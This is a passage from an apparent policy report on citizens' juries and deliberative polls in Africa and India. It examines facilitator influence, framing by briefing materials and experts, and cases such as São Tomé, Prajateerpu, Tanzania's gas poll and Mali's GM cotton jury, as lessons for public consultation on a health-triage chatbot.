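
| Sample | Effective size | Margin of error | Chance of including nobody from a 5% minority |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 people, simple lottery | 15 | 25 points | 46% |
| 30 people, simple lottery | 30 | 18 points | 21% |
| 400 people, simple lottery | 400 | 5 points | under 1% |
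| 400 people, four per village | about 270 | 6 points | under 1% |

All these figures assume that everyone invited accepts, so the real uncertainty is larger. The last column supports Uganda's decision to choose its fifteen jurors by experience.

Jurors' votes also stop being independent once they have spent days together. The 30 Gambian members reached about 90% agreement across their recommendations after several rounds of discussion and voting. They had persuaded one another, and one good speaker might have moved ten votes, so the figure doesn't show that 90% of North Bank residents would agree.

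A small jury's result is also easier to tilt than a poll's. Placing three friendly members among 30 shifts the vote by up to 10 percentage points, while the same shift in a poll of 400 would take 40 people. If the ministry needs to know how many people in the country agree with a jury, it can run a proper survey afterwards using the jury's wording.

### Discussion leaders in São Tomé

In 2004 São Tomé and Príncipe, a small island state off Central Africa, held a national forum on its economic priorities as it expected oil revenue. Citizens met in 148 groups at 56 sites, each with a discussion leader. The organisers took the unusual step of assigning leaders to meetings at random, so systematic differences between one leader's groups and another's must come from the leaders or from chance. If leaders had worked in their home areas, a group might have shared its leader's opinions because both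 reflected local feeling.

Humphreys, Masters and Sandbu (2006), in *The Role of Leaders in Democratic Deliberations*, found that the identity of the person leading a meeting accounted for more than a third of the variation in many of the groups' conclusions. Some leaders did not go where the organisers had assigned them, so the researchers also constructed a version of the data based on the planned assignments. Leaders' personal traits seem to have mattered too. When the researchers averaged the answers for each leader, gender still had a strong effect on two questions and age on two others, and each explained 10% to 20% of the variation.

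They also interviewed people privately before and after the forum, in districts with 86% of the country's voters. Average opinion changed significantly on only one question, the preferred tax rate. The average fell from 16% to 11% while the median stayed at 10%, so the change came from people with unusual views.

The leaders therefore had a clearer effect on what the groups reported than on what members privately believed. A leader might have persuaded members only briefly, dissenters might have kept quiet, or the leader might have recorded a conclusion that few members shared. Humphreys and colleagues cannot separate these explanations because the same person led the discussion and reported its outcome. They suggest that future experiments give these two roles to different people. They also acknowledge that people may have repeated their earlier answers in the second interview to look consistent,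 which would hide real persuasion. Leaders can also move different groups in opposite directions without changing the average.

Misreporting would be the most troubling of these possibilities for a government that wants to know what its citizens think, but it is also the easiest to prevent, because members can fill in their own answers.

### How much of the leader effect was luck

The figure of one third needs a correction because each leader in São Tomé ran only about four meetings on average. Averages over so few meetings will differ from leader to leader by chance, so the share of variation that leaders appear to explain (R-squared) will be above zero even if they have no influence. In that case, with k leaders and n meetings, its expected value is (k − 1) / (n − 1). If every meeting had a different leader, R-squared would be 100% regardless of the leaders' influence.

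When Humphreys and colleagues averaged answers by leader, they had 30 to 40 averages for each question, which gives a good idea of the number of leaders. With that many leaders and 148 meetings, chance alone would produce an R-squared (the share of variation that leaders appear to explain) of 20% to 27%. An observed value of one third is above that range, but not by much. The standard adjustment for the number of leaders reduces one third to between 9% and 17%, and one half to between 32% and 38%.

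In *Leadership or luck?*, Berry and Fowler use randomisation to test whether leaders affect outcomes. They shuffle the leaders many times and check how often the shuffled data produce an effect as large as the real one. They found significant effects for political leaders, especially outside democracies, and for sports coaches. Contrary to what many people would have guessed, they found little evidence that chief executives influence how their companies perform.

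The São Tomé result holds up reasonably well. Humphreys and colleagues ran tests that account for the number of leaders. After also allowing for differences between locations, they could reject the hypothesis of no leader effect for nine of the twelve questions at the 10% significance level and for seven at the 5% level. If leaders had no influence, about one question in twelve would pass at the 10% level by chance. The same groups answered all twelve questions, so the results are not independent, but chance is still a poor explanation for nine. The researchers have posted their data and code, so anyone can repeat the correction question by question.

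It is harder to say what a given R-squared means for an actual meeting. In a footnote, Humphreys and colleagues set out a simple model of a group choosing between two options. Left alone, the group would pick option 1 with probability q. A share α of leaders favour option 1. A leader who dislikes the group's choice manages to reverse it with probability β, which is the number that matters for capture. Groups whose leader favours option 1 then choose it with probability q + (1 − q)β, and groups whose leader opposes it do so with probability q(1 − β). The difference between the two is exactly β. It follows that

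R² = α(1 − α)β² / [p(1 − p)], where p = (1 − β)q + βα

and p is the overall share of groups choosing option 1. R-squared can never be larger than β in this model, so it gives a minimum for how often leaders can get their way. If opinion is evenly split among both leaders and groups (α and q both one half), the formula reduces to R² = β². The corrected range of 9% to 17% would then mean that leaders who disliked their group's answer reversed it between 30% and 41% of the time. That is lower than the 58% implied by the uncorrected figure of one third, but it would still be enough to change the outcome of a close national debate if most leaders leaned the same way.

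The method cannot detect a bias that all the leaders share. R-squared measures differences between leaders, and São Tomé had no leaderless groups for comparison. If a ministry chose all its facilitators from its own staff, and they all gently encouraged people to accept its chatbot, the measured leader effect could be close to zero.

### Whose subjects get taken up in Indian villages

Participants also have unequal influence, even when the leader is fair. India has a lot of evidence on this because its constitution provides for village assemblies (gram sabhas), where residents can question officials and raise local problems. These are open meetings rather than mini-publics, but people of very different social standing have to share speaking time.

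*Deliberative Democracy in an Unequal World* (Parthasarathy, Rao and Palaniswamy, 2019) used software to analyse transcripts of these assemblies in rural South India, to measure whether people were heard as well as whether they spoke. Such software groups words that tend to occur together into topics, such as water or roads, and estimates how much of each speech deals with each topic. Researchers can then check whether later speakers stay on a topic that a woman raised and whether an official's reply is about it.

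Citizens used the assemblies to challenge elected officials, demand transparency and supply information about what their villages needed. But women were less likely than men to speak, set the agenda or get a relevant response from state officials.

Some village presidencies are reserved for women. Parthasarathy and colleagues found that female citizens in those villages were more likely to be heard, although the quotas had little effect on whether they spoke. This suggests that the person leading a meeting affects what happens to a comment after someone makes it, and that counting how often women speak would not show the improvement.

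A programme in Tamil Nadu addressed speech more directly, using women's self-help groups to build confidence and social ties. In *Unheard Voices*, Parthasarathy and colleagues compared matched transcripts and found that the programme raised women's attendance and made them more likely to speak. They sensibly treated control of the agenda and relevant replies from officials as separate outcomes. For example, a woman at a meeting on triage chatbots might ask whether the system will understand her mother's dialect, and an official might reply that the ministry plans to equip 200 clinics. The minutes would show that she spoke and the government replied, even though her question went unanswered.

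Sex is only one source of unequal standing. In *Deliberative Democracy in India*, Parthasarathy and Rao trace the ideas behind Indian village democracy to Gandhi and B. R. Ambedkar. Gandhi wanted self-governing villages to be the basis of the new state. Ambedkar, who chaired the committee that drafted the constitution and came from a caste that others treated as untouchable, thought that giving power to villages would give it to whoever already dominated them. His worry applies to any mini-public in which a landowner and his labourers deliberate together. Organisers could check for such domination with the same measures of speaking and being heard, if the transcript records each speaker's caste, occupation or landholding as well as their sex.

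### Why deliberative polls show less domination

Results from deliberative polls are more reassuring. *Deliberative Distortions?* examines 21 of them, with 2,601 combinations of a discussion group and an issue. It defines domination as members' opinions moving toward those of the socially advantaged, and finds that this does not happen routinely or strongly. The faint pattern that does appear runs in the opposite direction. The study also finds no strong tendency for groups to become more extreme or for their members' opinions to converge.

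This conflicts with the São Tomé findings less than it seems to, because a group can follow its discussion leader without moving toward the views of its richest members. If leaders pull different groups in opposite directions, there may also be no overall drift toward anyone's views. And even if domination was not routine, a few people may still have taken over particular groups.

Much of the difference probably comes from how the two exercises recorded opinions. Participants in a deliberative poll answer confidentially, and the moderator never writes down a conclusion for the group. In São Tomé, the outcomes were group answers that the leader recorded. Private interviews there found little average change in opinion, so the forum might also have looked fairly free of domination if Humphreys and colleagues had relied only on those interviews, as a deliberative poll would.

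Training may also help, because moderators who have practised keeping their views to themselves should have less influence than local leaders with opinions about oil money. Mixing the groups between sessions may help too, because it limits the time any one leader spends with the same people. But neither study varied these features experimentally, so we cannot tell how much each contributes. Confidential answers seem the safest choice, since they keep the leader out of the reporting step even if other safeguards fail.

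### Keeping one voice from taking over

Private questionnaires are less useful to a citizens' jury, which has to produce a joint text and so needs someone to run the discussion and someone to draft. The Gambian assembly had two experienced facilitators who knew the region. They had prepared with three days of training from Pete Bryant of the British organisation Shared Future and had exchanged experiences with the organisers of Malawi's juries. Early on, differences of gender and status allowed one man to dominate. The facilitators responded by repeating the rules on equal participation and reminding members that the work belonged to all of them. They also avoided giving their own opinions.

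Language was another possible source of inequality. The assembly worked in Fula, Mandinka and Wolof, and members approved the recommendations in each. If the organisers had used English, the country's official language, the most educated members would have interpreted for everyone else and could have decided what to pass on.

Some evidence suggests that the members had real control. They told the organisers that the question was too broad, and they voted in several rounds to choose and rank six priority areas. But much of this account comes from people who organised or facilitated the assembly, and they are unlikely to notice their own influence. These organisers and facilitators helped members put their solutions into policy language and tried to keep the recommendations in line with national plans and laws. Such help makes a text more useful to a minister, but it could also replace the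 group's opinion with somebody else's, as in São Tomé. Members should therefore hear the final wording read back to them and have a chance to reject it.

The organisers of Mali's 2010 juries on agricultural research dealt with differences in status by dividing jurors into four commissions: farmers and forest users, women, herders and fishermen, and food processors. Each commission deliberated separately and wrote its own recommendations, so a woman could raise a problem without first needing a man to let her speak. However, separate groups never have to persuade each other, and anyone who later merges their reports can quietly drop inconvenient points. Publishing all the reports alongside any merged version would make such omissions much harder to hide.

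Organisers who hold dozens of meetings can check for leader effects themselves. They should assign facilitators at random, have someone else record the conclusions, and publish each group's results with the facilitator's name or code. A researcher can then shuffle the facilitator labels across groups in the data, as Berry and Fowler recommend. With 30 jurors in three groups and two facilitators, no statistical test could distinguish a persuasive facilitator from a group that happened to agree with her. Small juries have to rely on recordings, outside observers and a confidential form that asks each member whether the report matches what the group decided.

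Choosing a facilitator for a jury on a triage chatbot would be awkward. The vendor's staff and the ministry's officials have an interest in the outcome. Nurses know the patients and speak the local languages, but they may fear for their jobs if the chatbot goes ahead, or for their relationships with their managers if it does not. A moderator from the capital would not have these conflicts but may not speak Chichewa well enough to notice when someone changes the subject. A reasonable compromise would be to pair a local facilitator from outside the health service with an independent note-taker and rotate them between groups. This would cost more than using clinic staff, so the ministry should budget for it from the start.

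## How experts and briefing materials shape the outcome

A facilitator influences one group at a time, but every group in a mini-public usually watches the same briefing film and questions the same experts. If the film leaves out an important objection, all the groups may miss it, and comparing them will not reveal the gap. Social scientists call this kind of influence "framing", where the way a question, its options and its evidence are presented affects people's answers.

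### Where framing enters

A health ministry that consults the public about a triage chatbot can't avoid some framing, because it has to describe the chatbot. People may react differently to "a tool that helps nurses" and "a program that decides who sees a doctor", even if both descriptions are accurate. The options the ministry offers matter as much as the wording of the question. If it offers only the chatbot or the present queues, participants aren't asked to consider hiring more nurses.

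The choice of witnesses determines which objections jurors hear from someone who can defend them under questioning. The briefing text or film gives jurors their first impression of the subject, and a film does this partly through music, faces and scenery, which fact-checkers are unlikely to correct. An interpreter's word choice can also influence jurors. Without a ready Chichewa phrase for "false negative", an interpreter might say "mistake" or the much worse-sounding "missed emergency".

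After the jurors have gone home, whoever writes up the results makes the last framing choices, deciding which remarks become conclusions and whether a vote of 17 to 13 appears as a split or as the view of "most members". Each framing choice may have a small effect, but the effects add up if people with the same opinion make all of them.

### Prajateerpu, a jury of Indian farmers

In June 2001, 19 people met as a jury at a farm centre in the Indian state of Andhra Pradesh to judge Vision 2020, the state government's plan for agriculture. The plan would consolidate small farms, mechanise them, and reduce the share of people living off the land from 70% to 40%. The World Bank and the British aid ministry, the Department for International Development (DFID), supported it. *Prajateerpu* (Pimbert and Wakeford, 2002), whose title means "people's verdict" in Telugu, gives a full account of the jury.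 Pimbert and Wakeford's two British research institutes organised the jury with Indian partners.

Eighteen of the 19 jurors were small farmers, and the other was a consumer from a city. Most of the farmers were Dalits, whom the caste system places at the bottom, or members of indigenous groups. Fourteen of the jurors were women. Researchers from the University of Hyderabad collected names from community groups and charities, interviewed the candidates in their villages, and chose people who were poor, open-minded and likely to speak up. The organisers decided against drawing names from the electoral roll because it omitted many poor people and some indigenous areas had no roll.

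The jurors first watched three half-hour films, each showing a possible future for Andhra Pradesh in 2020. The first showed life under the government's plan. The second showed farmers growing organic crops for export. The third showed villages producing food mainly for themselves and nearby markets, an idea that owes much to Gandhi. The jurors then questioned 13 witnesses over four days, including a senior state agriculture official, a representative of the biotechnology company Syngenta, and an official from an international organic farming federation. Each witness could speak for 35 minutes and take questions for another 40. Jurors could choose one of the three futures, combine parts of them or write their own.

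The jurors questioned the witnesses sharply. When the Syngenta representative said that nobody forces a farmer to adopt new technology, one juror told a story about a neighbour who gives up porridge for Horlicks, a malted drink, and feels superior for a few weeks, until she notices that she is getting weaker and goes back to porridge. The juror explained that a farmer who tries a bad seed can also change back, but only after a big loss. Another juror asked the agriculture official about deaths from pesticides. He answered that this was "in the hands of God", and some jurors were so offended that they asked no more questions that day. This suggests that a government can lose an argument through its choice of witness, even when the organisers give it a fair hearing.

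The jury rejected almost every part of the plan. It opposed moving people off the land, consolidating farms, contract farming, machines that replace labour, and genetically modified (GM) crops. It asked for community control over land, water and seeds, and for farming that did not require loans.

### How much the organisers shaped the verdict

The films are the weakest part of the design. Michel Pimbert wrote the scripts with P. V. Satheesh of the Andhra Pradesh Coalition in Defence of Diversity. The coalition campaigns for sustainable farming and helped organise the jury. The published summary of the first film describes Vision 2020 as "a success for classical economists and international banks" and shows small farmers going out of business. In the second film, supermarkets squeeze out small organic growers. The third shows thriving markets, better living standards and young people returning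 to the countryside, and its summary mentions no drawbacks. A more balanced third film could have shown a drought in a district that depended on its own grain.

Pimbert and Wakeford describe the films as prompts for discussion. Two members of an outside oversight panel had reviewed the scripts for fairness. One panel member, Y. Divanjulu Naidu, who coordinated the local organisation AME, conceded that the films were "a bit of caricature at times" but thought they helped jurors see the larger picture. The second film implied that supermarkets would dominate organic exports, but the organic federation's witness told the jury that they need not. Jurors could hear a film challenged only if a witness happened to notice the problem.

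Three of the most relevant witnesses, the World Bank, DFID and the International Trade Centre (which promotes exports from poorer countries), sent no one despite repeated invitations. The Bank formally declined three days before the start. The organisers were not to blame, but the plan's foreign backers never had to explain it to the jurors, who did not hear their best arguments.

One of the three facilitators was less fluent in the Telugu of some regions, which caused misunderstandings on the first day. The team then had the more fluent facilitators lead.

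The oversight panel, chaired by a retired Supreme Court judge, found the process fair. But several of its five members had ties to the project. One worked for the Dutch government's aid agency, which provided 65% of the money. Another belonged to an indigenous group that had supplied names of potential jurors, and a third worked for ActionAid, the charity that employed one of the facilitators. Their judgement may still be right, but a panel without such ties would have been more convincing to a hostile minister.

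The jury's report caused a row in Britain after its launch at Parliament in March 2002. Kuruganti, Pimbert and Wakeford write in *The people's vision* that DFID complained to the two institutes, that one of the report's two authors was soon suspended and the other faced disciplinary action, and that one institute withdrew the report. The institutes reversed these measures after protests in India, threats of union action and pressure from board members.

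A year later Stirling, Gaventa and colleagues (2003), in *Contributions on issues of representation in citizen juries and similar participatory approaches*, debated the methods in print. Keith Bezanson and Nigel Cross, the directors of the two institutes, objected to the selection of jurors and especially to the three scenarios. They thought the groups supplying the names probably opposed modern farming on principle. They did not object to seeking out such opponents, but wanted the report to acknowledge the bias and interpret the verdict accordingly.

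The report lists "no close connection to NGOs or political parties" as a criterion for selecting jurors. Francisco Sagasti, a Peruvian development expert, doubted that this was compatible with the criterion of being articulate, because articulate farmers have usually dealt with charities or political parties. The report partly supports his doubt, since it also states that every participant had some involvement with a local group. Sagasti also suspected that the half-day of games and introductions had made jurors reluctant to disagree with one another.

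Priya Deshingkar and Craig Johnson of the Overseas Development Institute questioned the jury's conclusion. In a year of fieldwork in Andhra Pradesh, they had found that many poor people wanted to leave farming but lacked the skills and money to do anything better. They also complained that the press and campaigners had focused on favourite causes and ignored what the jurors said about debt, corruption and access to markets. This second complaint is about framing after the jury had finished, when the organisers no longer controlled it.

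Others in the exchange defended the jury. John Gaventa, of one of the two institutes, argued that no sample could truly represent a society as complex as India's. He considered it legitimate to choose poor farmers who could act on the results, if the organisers said so openly. He also wondered whether anyone would have questioned the method if the jurors had endorsed the government's plan. L. David Brown of Harvard University accepted that the scenarios might have been unbalanced, but was not surprised that small farmers disliked futures in which they lost their land.

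Kuruganti and her co-authors reply that the jurors wrote a new vision instead of picking one of the three on offer. They also point out that the critics had not attended the hearings, had not consulted the video archive of them, and received much of their funding from DFID. The funding is a good reason to check the critics' arguments carefully, but it does not make them wrong. The same standard would count against a film whose scriptwriter campaigned for one side.

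The claim that jurors wrote their own vision is partly right. They demanded compensation for deaths in agriculture and asked the government not to take away their ration cards, neither of which appears in the summary of the third film. But most of the verdict is close to that film, including the calls for local markets, farm-saved seed, land redistribution and subsidies for organic methods. Poor farmers might well have asked for these things without seeing any film. No second jury watched different films, so nobody can tell how much the films influenced the verdict.

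Andy Stirling, a science policy researcher, proposed a more useful way to judge such exercises. Public deliberation can open up a debate by showing how conclusions depend on assumptions and by bringing in people whom officials have ignored. It can also close a debate down by justifying one particular decision. Organisers who want to close a debate have to claim that their jury was representative and independent, and anyone who dislikes the result will attack those claims. Opening up a debate only requires showing that the jurors raised points that deserve an answer.

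Prajateerpu broadened the debate about Vision 2020. Its jurors identified problems with the plan, such as debt from buying seeds and chemicals, that some official witnesses dismissed or could not discuss. It is much weaker evidence that the farmers of Andhra Pradesh rejected the plan, although the organisers encouraged that reading by publishing a single "people's verdict". They also had too little time to explore how priorities differed between farmers on dry plains and those on irrigated coastal land, so the facilitators asked for recommendations that most jurors could accept.

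### A national experiment in Tanzania

An experiment can show whether people would have changed their minds without the meeting, which Prajateerpu could not. Tanzania discovered large reserves of natural gas off its southern coast in 2010. In *Deliberative Democracy and the Resource Curse*, Sandefur, Birdsall and colleagues (2020) tested how information and deliberation affected people's views on what to do with the gas revenue.

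Interviewers first surveyed 2,001 adults in 200 villages and urban neighbourhoods, chosen to represent the country. In 100 of those places, picked at random, they invited seven of every ten respondents to watch a half-hour film on the gas and the arguments for and against various policies. All 702 watched it. The researchers then randomly chose 401 of these viewers for a deliberative poll in Dar es Salaam in April 2015, which 370 of them attended. The other 301 saw only the film. Most of the remaining 1,299 respondents lived in places where nobody saw it, and the rest were neighbours of viewers, so the researchers could check whether opinions spread through a village.

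The two-day event followed the usual format of small-group discussions and expert panels. Some weeks later, interviewers phoned all the original respondents and reached 1,857 of them (93%).

Sandefur and colleagues combined the answers into six indices and measured the effects in standard deviations, which reflect how widely people's answers vary. An effect of 0.27, for example, would move someone from the 50th percentile to about the 61st. The figures below compare each group with people who received neither treatment.

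| Index | Film only | Film and deliberation |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge about the gas | +0.13 | +0.33 |
| Support for extracting and exporting it | −0.02 | +0.27 |
| Support for saving the revenue | +0.01 | −0.04 |
| Support for paying cash to citizens | −0.01 | −0.29 |
| Support for social services over infrastructure | +0.03 | +0.13 |
| Support for transparency and oversight | +0.02 | +0.14 |

The film taught people something about the gas but had no detectable effect on their opinions, and the viewers' neighbours showed no change. Deliberation increased support for exports and social services and reduced support for cash payments. The paper's text gives the effect on social services as about 0.3, but its results table gives 0.13. The effect on transparency is less certain because its margin of error just includes zero, though it passed the researchers' test for multiple comparisons. The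 estimates for deliberation include the 31 people who were invited to Dar es Salaam but did not go, so the effect on those who took part was probably slightly larger.

The people invited to deliberate moved noticeably but modestly further than the control group toward selling the gas rather than using it for energy at home, by about 0.7 points on a seven-point scale.

Standard economic advice is to save much of a windfall, but Tanzanians did not want to. One question described the alternative to saving as spending now "even if that means that in the future there will be nothing left". People still leaned toward spending, even though the wording made it sound unattractive.

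Between the two surveys, people who had deliberated moved almost a full point toward spending on the same seven-point scale. The control group moved nearly as much without any meeting. Both shifts may have come from the change from face-to-face interviews to phone calls, or from something in the news. Without the control group, a researcher might have concluded that two days of discussion had made Tanzanians more impatient.

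### Learning or expert influence

Sandefur and colleagues found that a half-hour film did not change opinions, but a package that added two days of discussion, expert panels and a trip to the largest city did. They conclude that the changes came from "deliberation per se" and not from information. However, the people who received the full package also learned more than those who saw only the film. The design therefore shows only that the package as a whole changed opinions. Any part of it could have caused the shift, including an impressive answer from an economist on the panel.

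To separate these explanations, researchers would need a group whose members heard the experts but did not talk to each other, or groups that heard different experts. If people reached similar conclusions whichever competent experts they questioned, learning would be the better explanation, but if their opinions followed those of their panel, the better explanation would be influence.

The results are some indirect evidence that participants did not simply defer to experts. Participants moved toward orthodox economics on exports and oversight, but not on saving. They also turned against cash payments, even though the Center for Global Development, the American think tank behind the experiment, had published two books on how such payments could work. However, Tanzanian officials and academics mostly opposed cash payments, so participants may have picked up this view from local experts on the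 panels.

A group of specialists and political leaders in Dar es Salaam also decided what people could discuss, by drawing up the list of policy questions before the first interview. Representatives of industry, civil society, government agencies and all three major parties helped write and approve the film. This is a much better safeguard than having two organisers write the script, as at Prajateerpu, because each group had a reason to object to slanted wording. But it can't protect against assumptions that all the groups share. A fisherman from the southern coast might have wanted to ask who would pay for damage to his fishing grounds, and none of the indices would have recorded that concern.

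Deliberation also affected some people more than others. Support for transparency rose considerably more among men than women, and richer participants changed their minds less about cash payments, which they had liked least initially. On most topics, though, deliberation had similar effects on people with more and less general knowledge. This counts against the view, which Tanzanian policymakers had expressed in private, that poorly educated citizens may not be able to deliberate.

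### Testing the facilitators

The Tanzanian team knew about the strong leader effects in São Tomé and designed the event to avoid them. They told facilitators to keep their opinions to themselves, assigned them to groups at random and collected participants' views individually. They also asked facilitators for their opinions in advance to check whether groups moved toward those opinions.

Participants showed little sign of adopting their facilitators' opinions. A one-unit difference in a facilitator's opinion was associated with a difference of only 0.02 in participants' later views, and the margin of error rules out anything much above 0.07. That is reassuring, but it covers only one type of influence. The study would not have detected a facilitator who kept steering people toward a view other than her own, perhaps because she thought the sponsors preferred it. Humphreys and colleagues had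 measured the total effect of individual leaders, but the researchers here could not, because each facilitator led only one session per topic.

The researchers also compared facilitators' and independent note-takers' written summaries of the discussions with participants' own answers. They report that facilitators' opinions had no effect on either set of summaries, but their table shows a significant effect of −0.35 in one set, which means those summaries leaned away from the facilitator's opinion. The text and the table differ on who wrote that set. Facilitators may have overcorrected because they worried about seeming biased. The main results don't depend on the summaries, but a citizens' jury that relied on a facilitator's report could misrepresent its participants' views even if the facilitator tried hard to be fair.

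The tests for influence from other participants were much less precise. Sandefur and colleagues found no sign that people moved toward the initial views of their group as a whole, or of its men, richer members or better-educated members. But the margins of error were wide enough to hide a moderate effect. In the test for richer members, for example, an influence of 0.2 would probably have gone undetected.

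### What people in Tamale did with expert advice

Surveys before and after an event show whether people changed their minds but not how they used what they heard, which transcripts can help show. In January 2015, 208 residents of Tamale, a city in northern Ghana, took part in a two-day deliberative poll on water, sanitation and food. The organisers drew them at random from the city's households, and 28% had never been to school. Chen (2020), in *How deliberative designs empower citizens’ voices*, analysed the briefing film and more than 3,000 contributions to the discussions.

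The 21-minute film replaced a written briefing because about a third of the participants could not read. Its speakers included professors, a nurse, city officials, a housewife with a vegetable plot, a water seller, a toilet attendant and a car wash operator who recycled his water. Seeing ordinary people treated as authorities on water probably made it easier for participants to trust their own experience, and may have made them less shy about describing their own wells.

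Participants took up many of the film's ideas but added conditions. They liked its suggestion of growing food in backyards, provided the city trained people to do it. They were more sceptical about lending money to mothers, because borrowers might run away with it. Some instead proposed local savings centres, known as susu, where people would deposit their own money. Experts had correctly identified that mothers could not afford balanced meals, and residents used their knowledge of their neighbours to suggest a solution that might work better.

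The group also disagreed about evidence. When they discussed banning the use of toilet wastewater on vegetables, one person blamed the practice for cholera. Another replied that such vegetables were cheap and that people ate them all the time without harm. The second speaker honestly described personal experience, but that experience was a poor guide to the risk of disease. Lay knowledge is most valuable on things people can observe for themselves, such as whether borrowers repay their loans.

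Chen scored a sample of 422 contributions by hand. People gave a reason for 90% of their opinions, and about a third of those reasoned opinions included an assumption, a condition or a suggested change. These figures are encouraging, but the bar was low. Saying that backyard farming is good because people can sell the produce counted as reasoning. Only 38 contributions (9%) were replies to other participants, though 97% of those had some substance. People mostly stated their own opinions, even though weighing other people's arguments is supposed to be the point of deliberation.

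Average support for farming only with clean water, even if that meant fewer vegetables, rose from 9.0 to 9.5 out of 10. Support for banning plastic carrier bags rose from 6.8 to 7.6. These changes favour public health and the environment, as the film did. Its summary of the arguments listed less disease, longer lives and cheaper health care on one side. On the other, it listed drawbacks that hardly anyone would find more important: extra energy use, the need to change people's habits, and the possibility that residents might not like "plants" near their homes, which could mean treatment plants or vegetation.

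In *Deliberation for Development*, Chirawurah, Fishkin and colleagues (2019) acknowledge that the Tamale poll had no control group but think it unlikely that outside events caused the changes. They may be right, since the proposals were quite specific and local. But on one question, opinions in Tanzania's control group moved further than this without any deliberation. The transcripts are therefore better evidence than the surveys, because they show residents improving on expert proposals, which changes in the news could not explain.

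### One briefing for many countries

International organisers also face the problem that a briefing suited to one country may not suit another. The Danish Board of Technology, which developed the consensus conference, faced this in September 2009 with World Wide Views on Global Warming. About 4,000 people in 38 countries met on the same day, in groups of roughly 100, ahead of the United Nations climate summit in Copenhagen. They received the same booklet, watched the same films and voted on the same multiple-choice questions, all translated into local languages. In a final session, they could write recommendations in their own words.

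Using the same briefing materials in every country makes the results easier to compare. If Indians and Danes read different booklets and gave different answers, the booklets might be the reason. Suppose 60% of people in one country and 50% in another would support a carbon tax after a neutral briefing, and the actual booklet adds 10 percentage points in both. The organisers would report 70% and 60%, which are both too high, but the gap between the countries would still be correct.

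The advantage disappears if the same booklet affects people in the two countries differently. If it adds 15 points in the first country and 5 in the second, the reported figures are 75% and 55%, and the gap has doubled from 10 points to 20. This could easily happen with a chapter on cutting emissions from cars and heating, which describes daily life in Copenhagen but might reasonably lead a farmer in Malawi to conclude that the problem is somebody else's responsibility.

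Gwendolyn Blue and Jennifer Medlock, two Canadian researchers, argued in a 2014 article in *Science as Culture* that the project's framing presented climate change largely as a scientific problem that called for a global agreement, which left little room for other ways of defining it. A participant who thought the real issue was land ownership, for instance, could discuss this at her table but could not vote for it. Tanzania's list of policy questions had a similar problem, but in this project the experts who chose the questions might live on a different continent from the participants.

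The final session allowed people to raise such issues, but written recommendations from dozens of meetings are hard to compare, and a negotiator in a hurry is more likely to quote a percentage. Organisers could instead keep a small set of common questions and let each country write the rest, along with its own examples. The results would be somewhat less comparable, but a health ministry in Peru or Malawi would get answers to questions it has the power to decide.

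## Effects on policy when the subject was an imported technology

Mini-publics can reach sensible conclusions that governments then ignore. Most AI rules are too recent for anyone to trace how public input affected them, so the best evidence comes from earlier technologies that countries imported. The closest precedent is genetically modified (GM) crops. A handful of foreign companies controlled them, and many poorer countries had to decide whether to allow them.

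Ownership of a GM crop can be split, much like ownership of a local chatbot built on an American model. Grain de sel's *OGM, du Mali au Burkina Faso, quels enjeux ?* (2008) explains that Burkina Faso kept the rights to its own cotton varieties, while the American company Monsanto owned the gene inserted into them. The American aid agency USAID promoted GM crops in West Africa and gave Mali's government much of its advice and funding for writing biosafety rules, the laws that govern how GM organisms may enter and be used.

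The importing state still controlled approval. Monsanto's regulatory manager for West Africa told a British newspaper in 2006 that the company could not enter a country without clear rules on biosafety and trials. Delaying the law therefore also postponed the crop's introduction.

### Mali's farmers judge GM cotton

Cotton brought in between half and three quarters of Mali's export earnings in the mid-2000s, but prices had fallen and the state cotton company was losing money. Researchers at the national agricultural institute proposed a five-year plan with USAID to develop and sell Bt cotton, starting with field tests in 2004. Bt cotton carries a soil bacterium's gene, which makes the plant poisonous to certain insects, so farmers should need less pesticide. Studies from China, India and South Africa had reported higher yields and profits. Many Malians were uneasy about the crop, partly because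 they cook with cottonseed oil.

In June 2005 the elected assembly of Sikasso, a cotton-growing region in southern Mali, held a workshop where participants decided to hold a public debate. The assembly asked Michel Pimbert, who had co-organised the Prajateerpu jury in India, and the Malian facilitator Boukary Barry to run it. *Let the people decide* (Pimbert and Barry, 2021) gives the fullest account. Swiss and Dutch government agencies paid about 90% of the cost, and the assembly and other Malian partners paid the rest.

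The jury had 45 members, all farmers, of whom 14 were women. Accounts of how they were chosen differ. Lekalake and Buchanan-Clarke report that the organisers drew 290 farmers at random and then applied further criteria, while Pimbert and Barry put the initial sample at 269. Bryant writes in *Mali's Farmers' Jury* that meetings in the seven districts produced the final list, and that an official from a farmers' organisation told him the organisation had helped choose the members. These accounts may describe different stages of the same process. If so, a lottery decided which farmers the organisers considered, and a farmers' organisation then had some say in who served.

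The hearings lasted five days in January 2006. Fourteen witnesses gave evidence, including scientists, officials and farmers from Mali, Burkina Faso, India, South Africa and Europe. Jurors had about as much time to question each witness as the witness had to speak. They then deliberated in four groups (large farmers, medium farmers, small farmers and women) and could call witnesses back.

These second interviews gave small farmers some of the most useful information for deciding whether to buy Bt cotton seed. T. J. Buthelezi, a South African who grew and supported Bt cotton, told them that the seed cost three times as much as ordinary hybrid seed in his country. Siaka Dembélé, a Malian scientist, explained that Mali lacked the laboratory equipment for safe GM research.

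All 45 jurors rejected GM crops for Mali, for different reasons. The large-scale farmers argued that only producers like themselves could profit from the technology, and that 98% of Malian producers were small-scale. The medium-scale farmers wanted scientists to improve traditional varieties and involve farmers at every stage of research. The small-scale farmers asked the government not to authorise any GM research. The women wanted a ban, the burning of illegal GM crops, and training in growing organic cotton and sesame.

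Lekalake and Buchanan-Clarke describe this as a rejection pending further evidence, but the recommendations that Pimbert and Barry reproduce contain no such condition.

### Who was missing from the hearings

The strongest advocates of Bt cotton, Monsanto, USAID, the French cotton company Dagris and the Syngenta Foundation (a charity linked to a seed company), sent no witnesses despite repeated invitations. The foundation's director explained, "We are not going to participate in something we cannot control." Monsanto recommended Buthelezi, but as a farmer, Buthelezi could not answer for the company's prices or contracts.

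One member of the jury's oversight panel said the numbers of supporters and opponents among the witnesses were perfectly balanced, but those numbers are a poor measure of balance when the technology's owner is absent.

Two Indian farmers made a particularly strong impression, and all four groups called them back. They described crop failures, debt and suicides after Bt cotton arrived in their district. They had made films for a study begun by the Andhra Pradesh Coalition in Defence of Diversity, a campaign that also helped write the Prajateerpu films. Pimbert and Barry note that the witnesses spoke only about their own district and that researchers sometimes dispute the link between Bt cotton and suicide elsewhere in India. The jurors heard from no Indian farmer who had done well from the crop.

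Language may have added to the unease. The Bambara expression that jurors used for GM organisms means "transformed mother", which is much more disturbing than "improved seed".

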